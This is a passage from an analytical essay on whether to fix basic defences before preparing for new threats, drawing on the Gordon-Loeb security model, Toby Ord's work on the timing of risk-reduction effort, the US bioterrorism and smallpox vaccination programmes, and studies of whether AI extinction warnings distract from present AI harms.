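For both formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that two mathematicians, Lelarge and Baryshnikov, later extended the result to many other formulas, and Active Cyber (2026) describes the model as a widely applied benchmark for planning. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the best amount approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100%. He also pointed out that there is no reason to think either original formula describes any real case.

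The model's limits matter more here than the exact percentage. Gordon and Loeb consider one threat at a time, so their model doesn't show how to divide money between an old threat and a new one. It treats all decisions and outcomes as simultaneous, so it can't represent a defence that takes years to build. It also assumes the firm can't affect the chance of an attack, so strengthening one system never sends the attacker to another. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because a decision-maker who faces ruin won't consider only the average result. A hospital might use the model to set its budget for preventing the theft of records, but a health ministry shouldn't use it to set its spending on preparing for an engineered pandemic.

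### The queue and the clock

A security team that has to finish the basics before it prepares for new threats may never start preparing. Suppose the team has a backlog of 500 flaws and fixes 100 a month, while 90 new ones appear each month. The backlog shrinks by 10 a month and clears in 50 months. If AI tools raise the number of new flaws to 100 a month, the backlog never shrinks.

Even if the queue clears, the work behind it may start too late. If a defence takes four years to build and the team starts it after 50 months, it will be ready a little over eight years from now. Some defences do take years, such as replacing the encryption that quantum computers could break. The team can wait for clearer signs of a threat before starting a six-month defence, but it can wait to start a four-year one only if those signs come at least four years before the threat. Strict order ranks work by the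 size of today's harm, so it doesn't account for how long each defence takes to build.

### The cost of starting too soon

Starting early can also waste effort. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

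He also gave reasons to do some kinds of work early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people have longer to use what they learn. People can also use early work to recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on this might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through stages that can't overlap, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain of this last reason, since the business examples he knew suggested it justified starting only a couple of years ahead.

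So in 2014 he advised building up people, money and influence first and leaving most of the specialist research until later, except for early research that would show whether a risk was credible. That exception matters for "fix the basics first" because a small study of a new threat costs little and may show that the threat deserves more money, or none.

Whether to delay work on a defence depends on how fast knowledge of the threat improves compared with how soon the threat may arrive. Suppose that a defence takes four years to build, that the threat has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and that designers who start now have a 50% chance of guessing its form correctly. Starting now gives a 66% chance of finishing before the threat arrives, and so a 33% chance of success. If waiting three years raises the chance of guessing correctly to 80%, the chance of finishing in time falls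 to 48%, but the chance of success rises to 38%, so waiting is better. If the yearly chance of arrival is 20% instead, starting now succeeds 20% of the time and waiting 17%, so starting now is better.

Ord's own forecast has moved earlier. In 2014, relying on a survey of experts, he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with a one-in-ten chance that it comes within three years. The term means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason for delay when the threat may be that close.

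Ord also argues that uncertainty about the date is no reason to wait, because it will probably last until the events begin, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He compares an official who carries on as usual to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He wants governments to do more to guard against an early arrival. However, he worries that people who already specialise in AI risk may be planning too much around one, and he still sees great value in projects that take many years, such as founding a new field of research.

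### Broad and targeted efforts

Philosophers who study how to influence the distant future have had a similar argument about general and specific work. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) distinguishes broad efforts, which rely on unforeseeable indirect benefits, from targeted efforts, which aim at particular effects. Improving education for talented young people is broad, and stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted. Most of the basics fall between the two. Patching, for example, has a definite purpose, unlike education, but it helps against many attackers.

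Beckstead concluded that nobody knew whether broad or narrow work did more good for the far future. He offered an argument for broad work, which the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes. Someone in 1500 who read about telephones in a novel, and wanted future people to communicate well over long distances, could have done little by sketching telephones and would have done better to become a teacher or defend science. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines someone of the same period who set out to save humanity from destruction and spent his life studying the Devil, a threat whose N, in the terms of the hospital example, was zero.

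Ord replied that the comparison is misleading, because most of the risk to humanity's survival now comes from technologies invented since about the middle of the twentieth century. People today can work on reducing the risk from nuclear weapons, which someone in 1500 could not have done. He also pointed out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so people who disagree about the merits of broad work should still favour targeted work with their next pound.

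How much that difference in funding matters depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so a pound added to work with 10,000 times the funding does a ten-thousandth as much good, unless that work was more valuable to begin with. This strongly favours the neglected work, provided somebody knows of a useful way to spend the money.

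Astronomers have prepared for an unlikely threat by tracking the vast majority of large asteroids near the Earth. Beckstead cites an estimate that the chance of an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth in a given century is about one in a million, and he says the tracking has substantially reduced the risk. General scientific progress made the tracking possible, which shows why such progress is hard to separate from preparation for specific threats.

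### The case for resilience

The most persuasive current argument for general defences comes from people who expect AI to change the world a great deal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They favour making society more resilient because that would help in many possible futures.

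Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning the models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want a broad range of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly the technology improves.

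Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them, so the argument isn't for carrying on as before. In one of their examples, a sceptic may say that AI won't bring cures quickly because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle but want to ask how they could become faster. In security, the same approach would mean asking why hospitals patch slowly and changing whatever delays them, instead of telling them again to patch.

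The hospital example shows why resilience is attractive. With one novel threat, the second unit of basics prevented £187,500 of loss, less than the £250,000 prevented by targeted preparation. If there were three such threats, each with an expected loss of £500,000 and coverage of 0.5, the second unit of basics would reduce all three and prevent £262,500, while a unit of targeted preparation would still reduce only one and prevent £250,000. General defences therefore become more valuable as the number of possible threats grows, but the increase depends on coverage. If coverage were only 0.1, there would have to be at least 14 threats of this size before the second unit of basics prevented more loss than targeted preparation.

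Resilience may no longer be so neglected. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls societal resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. The foundation may not spend all of that money, and "resilience" is vague enough to cover many things. But if money on that scale reaches the work, the next pound will do less good there than it would have before.

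One reply from people who expect rapid change is that the threats differ greatly in size. If one threat is far larger than the rest and general defences barely reduce it, protection against the smaller ones doesn't make up for it. Loss of control over a superintelligent AI might be such a threat, since a society can't recover from a disaster that leaves nobody able to rebuild. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls work on governance and alignment extremely urgent and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against its argument. The main disagreement is over how likely such a threat is and how soon it could come.

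Another reply is that a plan that helps in many futures may not be the one that does the most good. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists as a common mistake choosing a plan that minimises regret over one that maximises impact. A resilience programme may be the plan people would regret least whatever happened, yet prevent less harm on average than preparing for one dangerous possibility. The difference could be very large for a threat that could end in extinction.

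Hospitals and governments may take years to adopt AI for useful work, which limits how fast it can transform them. The same slowness delays their defences. A hospital needs budgets, staff and approvals to improve its defences, but an attacker doesn't need the hospital's permission to use AI against it. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, building resilience will also take a long time, so work on it has to start well before the threat is certain.

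Alongside the work on resilience, Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. These tests are targeted preparation, meant to give early warning if AI begins to automate its own development. So far, expert reviewers have rejected the agents' papers.

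## What the American bioterrorism programmes did to public health

The claim that preparing for a new threat takes money and staff from ordinary work has a well-documented precedent. From the late 1990s, the United States paid its health services to prepare for biological attacks, and critics complained that common diseases were killing far more people.

According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for stronger defences, including a stockpile of medical supplies for civilians and planning for an influenza pandemic. That year D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, called for substantial new funding. In *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, Henderson (1998) named smallpox and anthrax as the agents of greatest concern.

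In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American offices and killed five people. *Progress and Peril* (Gursky, 2003) reports that the following June, Congress passed an act granting almost $1.6 billion to prepare for bioterrorism, outbreaks of infectious disease and other health emergencies.

### The accusation of diversion

Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel had begun objecting before the anthrax letters, publishing an editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1999. According to Democracy Now! (1999), the critics said that funding for bioterrorism programmes had grown substantially since 1994, often at the expense of existing health programmes, and feared that the military would come to dominate public health.

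In *Bioterrorism Preparedness*, Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002) accused the government of exaggerating the threat, diverting resources from more urgent needs, adopting useless or dangerous measures, and tying health services too closely to the armed forces, the police and the intelligence agencies. They worried that these ties might lead people who distrust the police, such as undocumented immigrants, to stop going to clinics.

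They compared the threat with ordinary harms to show that it was small. Researchers had counted 285 incidents worldwide since 1976 in which someone used chemical or biological weapons, and most of these incidents did little harm to people. Each year in the United States alone, contaminated food killed about 5,000 people and influenza contributed to about 20,000 deaths.

These figures show where the harm had been, but a rare catastrophe may not appear in 25 years of records. "Dark Winter", a 2001 war game, ended with a million Americans dead of smallpox. If an attack on that scale had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of 5,000 deaths a year, as many as contaminated food. If the chance were 0.01%, the average would be 100. The comparison depends on the probability, which nobody knew. Sidel and his co-authors gave two reasons to think it was low: they argued that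 only states with advanced military and scientific programmes could mount such an attack, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had failed to make a usable biological weapon despite ample money and years of trying.

Their evidence of diversion was weaker. They pointed out that the National Institutes of Health planned to increase spending on bioterrorism research by 116% in 2002, from $43 million to $92.7 million. But by their own figures, spending on research would also rise by 54% for AIDS vaccines, 42% for diabetes and 38% for prostate cancer. Bioterrorism spending was growing faster from a small base, and the figures don't show that it took money from the others. The evidence from California was more direct. Preparations there threatened to cost county governments another $80 million, and those governments also paid for most of the social services that poor people used.

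Sidel and colleagues made a stronger argument when they asked what else the money could buy, which is the version of "fix the basics first" that compares different uses of the same funds. Tuberculosis was killing about 450,000 people a year in India, and treatment cost about $15 a person. They thought that $30 million a year for a few years could virtually eliminate the disease there. That would roughly cover treatment for the two million new patients each year, but it probably leaves too little for finding them and making sure they finish their treatment. Even so, the money could have saved many lives. The comparison doesn't show that Congress would have sent the money to India if it had not spent it on bioterrorism.

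Supporters of the programmes answered the accusation of diversion by pointing to "dual use", meaning that laboratories and disease surveillance paid for as biodefence would also help against natural outbreaks. The critics also wanted better laboratories and surveillance, but thought it unwise to justify them by fear of an exaggerated threat, because security agencies would then set the priorities.

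Two years later, Sidel and Levy (2004), in *Terrorism "Preparedness"*, conceded that some of the spending had improved preparation for natural diseases. But they argued that cuts elsewhere had outweighed the gains, and that the new money had drawn health workers away from posts where they were needed. For example, they thought this diversion of attention and a shrinking budget had both contributed to Seattle's worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years.

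The original three critics, Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), were harsher. In *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, published in the *American Journal of Public Health*, they wrote that the programmes had contributed to death, illness and waste "without evidence of benefit". They noted that investigators had linked the 2001 anthrax to secret American military laboratories, so the attack might never have happened without biodefence research. They expected further expansion to waste more resources and make accidental or deliberate releases more likely. They based most of their case on the attempt to vaccinate health workers against smallpox.

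### Why officials feared smallpox

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the only known stocks of the virus were in two repositories, one in Russia and one in the United States. Some people feared that other governments had kept stocks too. By late 2002, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, which it suspected of having the virus.

In December 2002, Graham Allison of Harvard's Belfer Center argued for urgent preparation in *Unprepared for Smallpox*, published in The Washington Post. An intelligence analyst had told senators that the likelihood of Saddam Hussein responding to an invasion with chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high". Yet the official schedule would not provide enough newly made and licensed vaccine for every American until 2004. Allison accepted that vaccinating people in advance would cause several hundred deaths and thousands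 of serious illnesses, but argued that if the country waited for an attack, thousands might die before the vaccine reached them. He concluded that, unless an Iraqi attack was imminent, the president should postpone the war until the United States was ready.

Allison's argument depended on his belief that health officials were treating smallpox as a distant possibility when the greatest danger was only months away. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* added that terrorists would look for and exploit any gap in the country's defences. The think tank therefore objected to a plan that kept vaccine from the general public until after an attack.

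Other defenders of vaccination thought people overestimated its dangers. Analysts quoted in *Why Has the Smallpox Program Stalled Out?* (2004) complained that the debate had confused the risk to healthy, carefully screened adults with the much greater risk to children and vulnerable patients. They also thought experience with natural smallpox was a poor guide to a deliberate release.

After the invasion, American inspectors found no evidence of smallpox in Iraq, and a Senate committee judged that the earlier intelligence had been weak. A threat that never materialises may still have been worth preparing for. But weak evidence is a good reason to prefer preparations that are cheap, harmless or useful for something else, and vaccinating hundreds of thousands of people in advance was none of these.

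### The vaccination campaign of 2003

The target for smallpox vaccination grew quickly. In June 2002, the government's expert advisory committee on immunisation recommended vaccinating only the teams that would investigate and treat the first cases, and its chairman suggested a limit of about 20,000 people. In July, newspapers reported that officials were considering half a million, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*. In October, the committee raised its figure to 500,000. Its members had realised that patients would go to the nearest emergency department rather than a designated smallpox hospital. They therefore allowed for about 100 staff at each of the country's roughly 5,100 acute-care hospitals, a calculation the chairman called "back-of-the-envelope".

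President George W. Bush announced the smallpox vaccination programme on 13 December 2002. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) describes its three phases. Health departments would first vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then up to 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters, and finally any members of the public who insisted. The president said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

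Voluntary vaccination of civilians began on 24 January 2003. Health departments vaccinated about 1,000 people in the first two weeks and then 3,000 to 5,000 a week. In late March, three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks, and doctors reported cases of heart inflammation. The weekly number fell below 1,500, and to a few hundred by the end of April. Congress did not pass a law to compensate injured volunteers until April, after vaccinations had slowed. In June the advisory committee recommended against going beyond the first group.

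By the end of July 2004, health departments had vaccinated 39,579 civilians, about 8% of the first phase's target, and in August they vaccinated five more. The armed forces, which could order their members to take part, vaccinated more than 631,000.

Most volunteers suffered no serious harm. *Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* covers 37,901 civilians and lists 822 reported adverse events. Of these, 100 were serious, including 85 hospitalisations, two permanent disabilities and three deaths. There were 21 cases of heart inflammation, about one per 1,800 people vaccinated. CIDRAP's *Study shows few serious problems among smallpox vaccinees* adds that six volunteers had heart attacks, two of them fatal.

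Such a reporting system records what happens after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. The Institute of Medicine noted that later research found no more heart attacks than expected among such people, though military doctors thought the vaccine probably did cause heart inflammation. Cohen and colleagues therefore went beyond the evidence on heart attacks when they wrote that several deaths had "resulted" from the programme. But they rightly complained that volunteers had taken a real risk for an uncertain benefit.

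### Staff time and money

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated the cost of vaccination at $10–15 per person, which left out the training, planning and publicity that a clinic needs. Two associations of health officials found that the actual cost ranged from $79 to $1,784 per vaccination, and their averages were $204 and $265. At those averages, all the civilian vaccinations would have cost between $8 million and $10.5 million.

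That is a small sum beside the $1.6 billion that Congress had granted, so the direct cost of the vaccinations can hardly explain why the campaign did so much damage. Health departments were short of staff, and because they couldn't hire and train nurses in 30 days, they had to take them from other work. In May 2003 the government offered another $100 million for the campaign, but one local official told Congress that this came too late, because her agency had already cut other commitments.

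The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* reports that the smallpox campaign led some local departments to delay childhood immunisations, cancel family planning clinics or cut their work on tobacco and on the health of mothers and children. One county was struggling with a tuberculosis outbreak while budget cuts and the campaign both strained its staff.

The most widely cited figure comes from a March 2003 survey by an association of local health officials, in which 79% of local agencies said that smallpox work had harmed their *other bioterrorism preparedness*. The question covered only preparation for attacks, so the figure doesn't show how many agencies cut routine services. The answers also came from managers who wanted more federal money, at the height of the campaign. Still, the figure is strong evidence that a rushed programme against one disease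 can interfere with broader preparation for the same kind of emergency.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had convened an expert committee at the CDC's request. The committee concluded that officials had never properly explained why they had chosen smallpox, why they wanted 500,000 volunteers or why the work was so urgent if no attack was imminent. It did not judge whether the decision to vaccinate was right. Many of the health workers who had supported vaccination in 2002 then declined to take the risk themselves.

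The committee also could not tell whether the country was better prepared. Nobody had defined preparedness for smallpox, so the number of people vaccinated became a substitute for it. The committee recommended that the CDC define preparedness, set goals and test regularly whether each state had met them. The failure to measure preparedness is a fair criticism of the programme, but it also weakens the critics' verdict, because the programme's benefit may have been large or small.

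Henderson said in July 2004 that emergency workers no longer needed to be vaccinated in advance, because the country now had enough vaccine for everybody. Buying that vaccine was also targeted preparation, but it took far less of local nurses' time than the vaccination campaign did, and it exposed nobody to side effects unless an emergency arose.

### What evaluators found

Andrea Staiti, Aaron Katz and John Hoadley, of the Center for Studying Health System Change, studied the bioterrorism money as a whole in *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (2003). They drew on visits to 12 communities chosen to represent the country, made from autumn 2002 into 2003, before and during the smallpox campaign. They reported that the attention to bioterrorism had strengthened public health infrastructure, improved communication and made health departments more visible and credible. They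 described the harm as modest, saying that departments had moved some staff and delayed some programmes. As the visits went on, people in the communities worried more that smallpox vaccination was drawing resources from routine immunisation, screening and health promotion.

The timing suggests that the smallpox campaign did more harm than the earlier bioterrorism funding, but doesn't prove it, because state budgets were also worsening in the same months.

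For *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (2004), the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner interviewed dozens of state, local and federal officials about the two years after September 2001, and checked their accounts against documents and press reports. Markowitz and Rosner found real gains, including better laboratories, more capacity to investigate outbreaks and more secure communications. But some health officials had feared from the first weeks that bioterrorism would distort their priorities. In some states, a recession that began before the attacks had already forced cuts, and the smallpox campaign made the budget problems worse. Markowitz and Rosner concluded that the early chance to rebuild public health was in danger.

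Interviewees could review the draft, which helps with accuracy but may also have softened criticism. Officials who run a programme are well placed to know what their staff stopped doing, but they are less likely to know how many people fell ill as a result.

Gursky conducted a third study, for the Century Foundation. She approached ten states and 35 local health departments of different sizes, and eight state officials and 34 local ones agreed to take part. She chose two to four local departments in each state, which let her compare how state and local officials were using the same federal grants. She promised participants anonymity, which probably made it easier for them to criticise the agencies that funded them.

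Her history of American public health explains why new money can leave ordinary work underfunded. Congress usually pays for health programmes with "categorical" grants, which departments must spend on a particular disease or group of people. A department with a categorical grant for smallpox can't use it to hire a tuberculosis nurse. "Block" grants let departments choose, but no natural group of supporters defends them, so politicians find them easier to cut. A bioterrorism grant may therefore be a poor way to pay for general public health and still be the only way Congress will approve.

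Gursky also shows that the neglect began long before the bioterrorism programmes. Since the middle of the twentieth century, health departments had gradually shifted their effort from tracking disease to treating people without insurance. By the 1990s, public health received about 1% of what American governments spent on health. Departments then lost much of their income from treating patients when Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for the poor, moved to managed care. Cancelling the bioterrorism programmes would not have fixed any of these problems.

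### How much the programmes displaced

None of the three studies compared departments that received bioterrorism money with similar ones that didn't. The grants went to every state, so there was no obvious comparison group. That makes it hard to separate the effects of the programmes from those of the recession.

Suppose a county has 50 nurses doing routine work and loses five of them in a recession. A bioterrorism grant pays for three new nurses, who do routine work when there is no emergency. The smallpox campaign then takes six nurses off routine work for three months, leaving 42. Without the federal programmes there would have been 45, so the programmes account for a loss of three during the campaign. Somebody comparing the 42 with the original 50 might blame the programmes for a loss of eight, but that includes the five nurses lost in the recession.

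When the campaign ends, the six nurses go back to routine work and the county has 48 nurses doing it, three more than it would have had without the grant. After another three months, it has made up the time it lost. If the grant instead requires the three new nurses to work only on bioterrorism, the county has 39 nurses on routine work during the campaign and 45 afterwards, so it never makes up the loss.

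Whether new funding crowds out routine work depends on the rules attached to the money, how quickly departments can hire and what Congress would have done otherwise. The evidence from 2003 shows that the smallpox campaign took staff from routine work for some months. It doesn't show that bioterrorism funding as a whole left public health worse off, and the gains in laboratories and outbreak investigation count against that claim. Nobody measured how many extra illnesses or deaths the delayed immunisations and cancelled clinics caused.

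The case also provides little evidence on whether preparing for a new threat diverts attention from existing ones. Sidel and colleagues feared that alarm about terrorism would distract people from ordinary disease, but Markowitz and Rosner found that the alarm brought health departments more sustained attention from politicians than they had received in years. That attention then faded as other priorities competed for money.

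### Later use against natural outbreaks

If the supporters of "dual use" were right, defences bought for a bioterrorist attack should also have helped when natural diseases arrived. Advocates of the basics usually have the reverse in mind, that basic public health measures would also help against unusual threats. The first chance to check the "dual use" claim came during the smallpox campaign.

In May and June 2003, people in six Midwestern states caught monkeypox (now called mpox), a relative of smallpox, from pet prairie dogs infected by imported African rodents. Health departments reported 71 confirmed or suspected cases. Smallpox vaccine also gives some protection against monkeypox, and doctors gave it to 30 people, 23 of them after exposure. The region had vaccine and trained vaccinators ready, and clinicians had recently learned to recognise diseases of this family. The Institute of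 Medicine thought the smallpox preparations had helped, although it relied mainly on officials' anecdotes.

The same outbreak exposed a failure in ordinary disease reporting. Local experts tried to identify the virus on their own, and nobody told the CDC for 13 days. In a smallpox attack, such a delay could have led to many deaths, however much vaccine the government had stockpiled.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which infected about 8,000 people worldwide and killed nearly 800, reached the United States in the same year. Smallpox vaccine was useless against it. The committee argued that natural outbreaks and attacks call for similar staff, training and communications. That gives reason to expect that the bioterrorism money helped, but it does not show how much. *US Civilian Smallpox Preparedness and Response Program, 2003*, by Strikas, Neff and colleagues, likewise credits the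 smallpox programme with improving preparation for other threats. One of them, Joseph Henderson, directed the CDC's office for terrorism preparedness, so their assessment is not independent.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, federal officials sent antiviral drugs and masks to the states from the national stockpile. The stockpile had grown out of concern about bioterrorism in the late 1990s, but separate money that Congress later approved for pandemic influenza paid for many of the drugs. This response is therefore better evidence for the value of a stockpile and a way to distribute it than for the value of preparing against smallpox or anthrax.

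Mpox is a clearer example. After the attacks of 2001, federal agencies stepped up their work on safer smallpox vaccines. When mpox spread through the United States in 2022, clinics vaccinated people at risk with Jynneos, which the government had helped develop to protect against smallpox. Ordinary mpox control would probably not have produced such a vaccine in time, because few people in rich countries had worried about the disease before.

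## Whether concern about future AI threats takes attention and money from present ones

The American bioterrorism programmes diverted health workers for a time, but they also drew political attention to public health. Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe expect a similar diversion without the benefit. They claim that the warnings make the public care less about present harms, take up politicians' time, or draw money away from addressing those harms. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false.

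### What the critics said in 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the paper's listed authors, objected to the letter nine days later.

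DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are already happening and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. It said it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..." Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

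That June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure of being right, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

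Price's argument matters here because people who call something a distraction assume that it is less important than whatever it displaces. If the chance of catastrophe is substantial, moving some attention towards it may be sensible. But his principle covers only which risks to take seriously, so a legislator who accepts it still has to decide how many hours to give each one.

### What people think after reading the warnings

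In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3).

In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

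Participants then rated outcomes including existential harms and immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Study 1 measured whether people thought AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people's answers might mix up likelihood with impact, so Study 2 measured separately how likely people thought each outcome was over the next ten years and how much impact they thought it would have if it occurred. Study 3 included all three measures.

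The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P-values account for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
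|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
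| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only the rise in Study 1 was statistically significant. In Study 3, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

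The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed the threshold. It is less than a twentieth of the scale's range and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The unadjusted P-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. So a large fall is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

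A more basic limit of the experiments is that ratings don't force anyone to choose. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but time spent campaigning about one can't be spent on the other. Studies 1 and 2 also asked people to rank the risks, which comes closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their verdict on the ratings. They also measured opinions soon after people had read five headlines, so the results don't show what years of such coverage might do.

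Hoes is careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Most of the critics in 2023 were worried about regulation, so the experiments test only part of what they said.

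Warnings of extinction may also motivate people too little to push other worries aside. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. This gives campaigners who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

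### News coverage

Existential risk makes up a fairly small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles, and sorted the effects into six groups. Harms to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related harms, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones.

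Critics could fairly point out that environmental damage, a present harm, received less coverage than extinction. The ranking also can't show what journalists would have written without warnings of extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that those warnings dominated the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) adds that journalists concentrate on tangible harms to society more than academic papers about AI risk do.

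Google search data supports the same conclusion. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after the alarm about extinction in spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and that spring. However, interest in all aspects of AI was growing at the time, so these searches might have grown even faster without that alarm.

### Political attention

American policymakers still addressed present harms in 2023, when warnings of extinction from AI were most prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a critic of the focus on hypothetical harms, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

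Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtable discussions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already working on present harms. A House of Lords committee later concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

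Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from the earlier emphasis on existential risk. Brookings approved, arguing that resources were increasingly limited and other AI risks were more urgent, but it still wanted policymakers to understand the existential threat.

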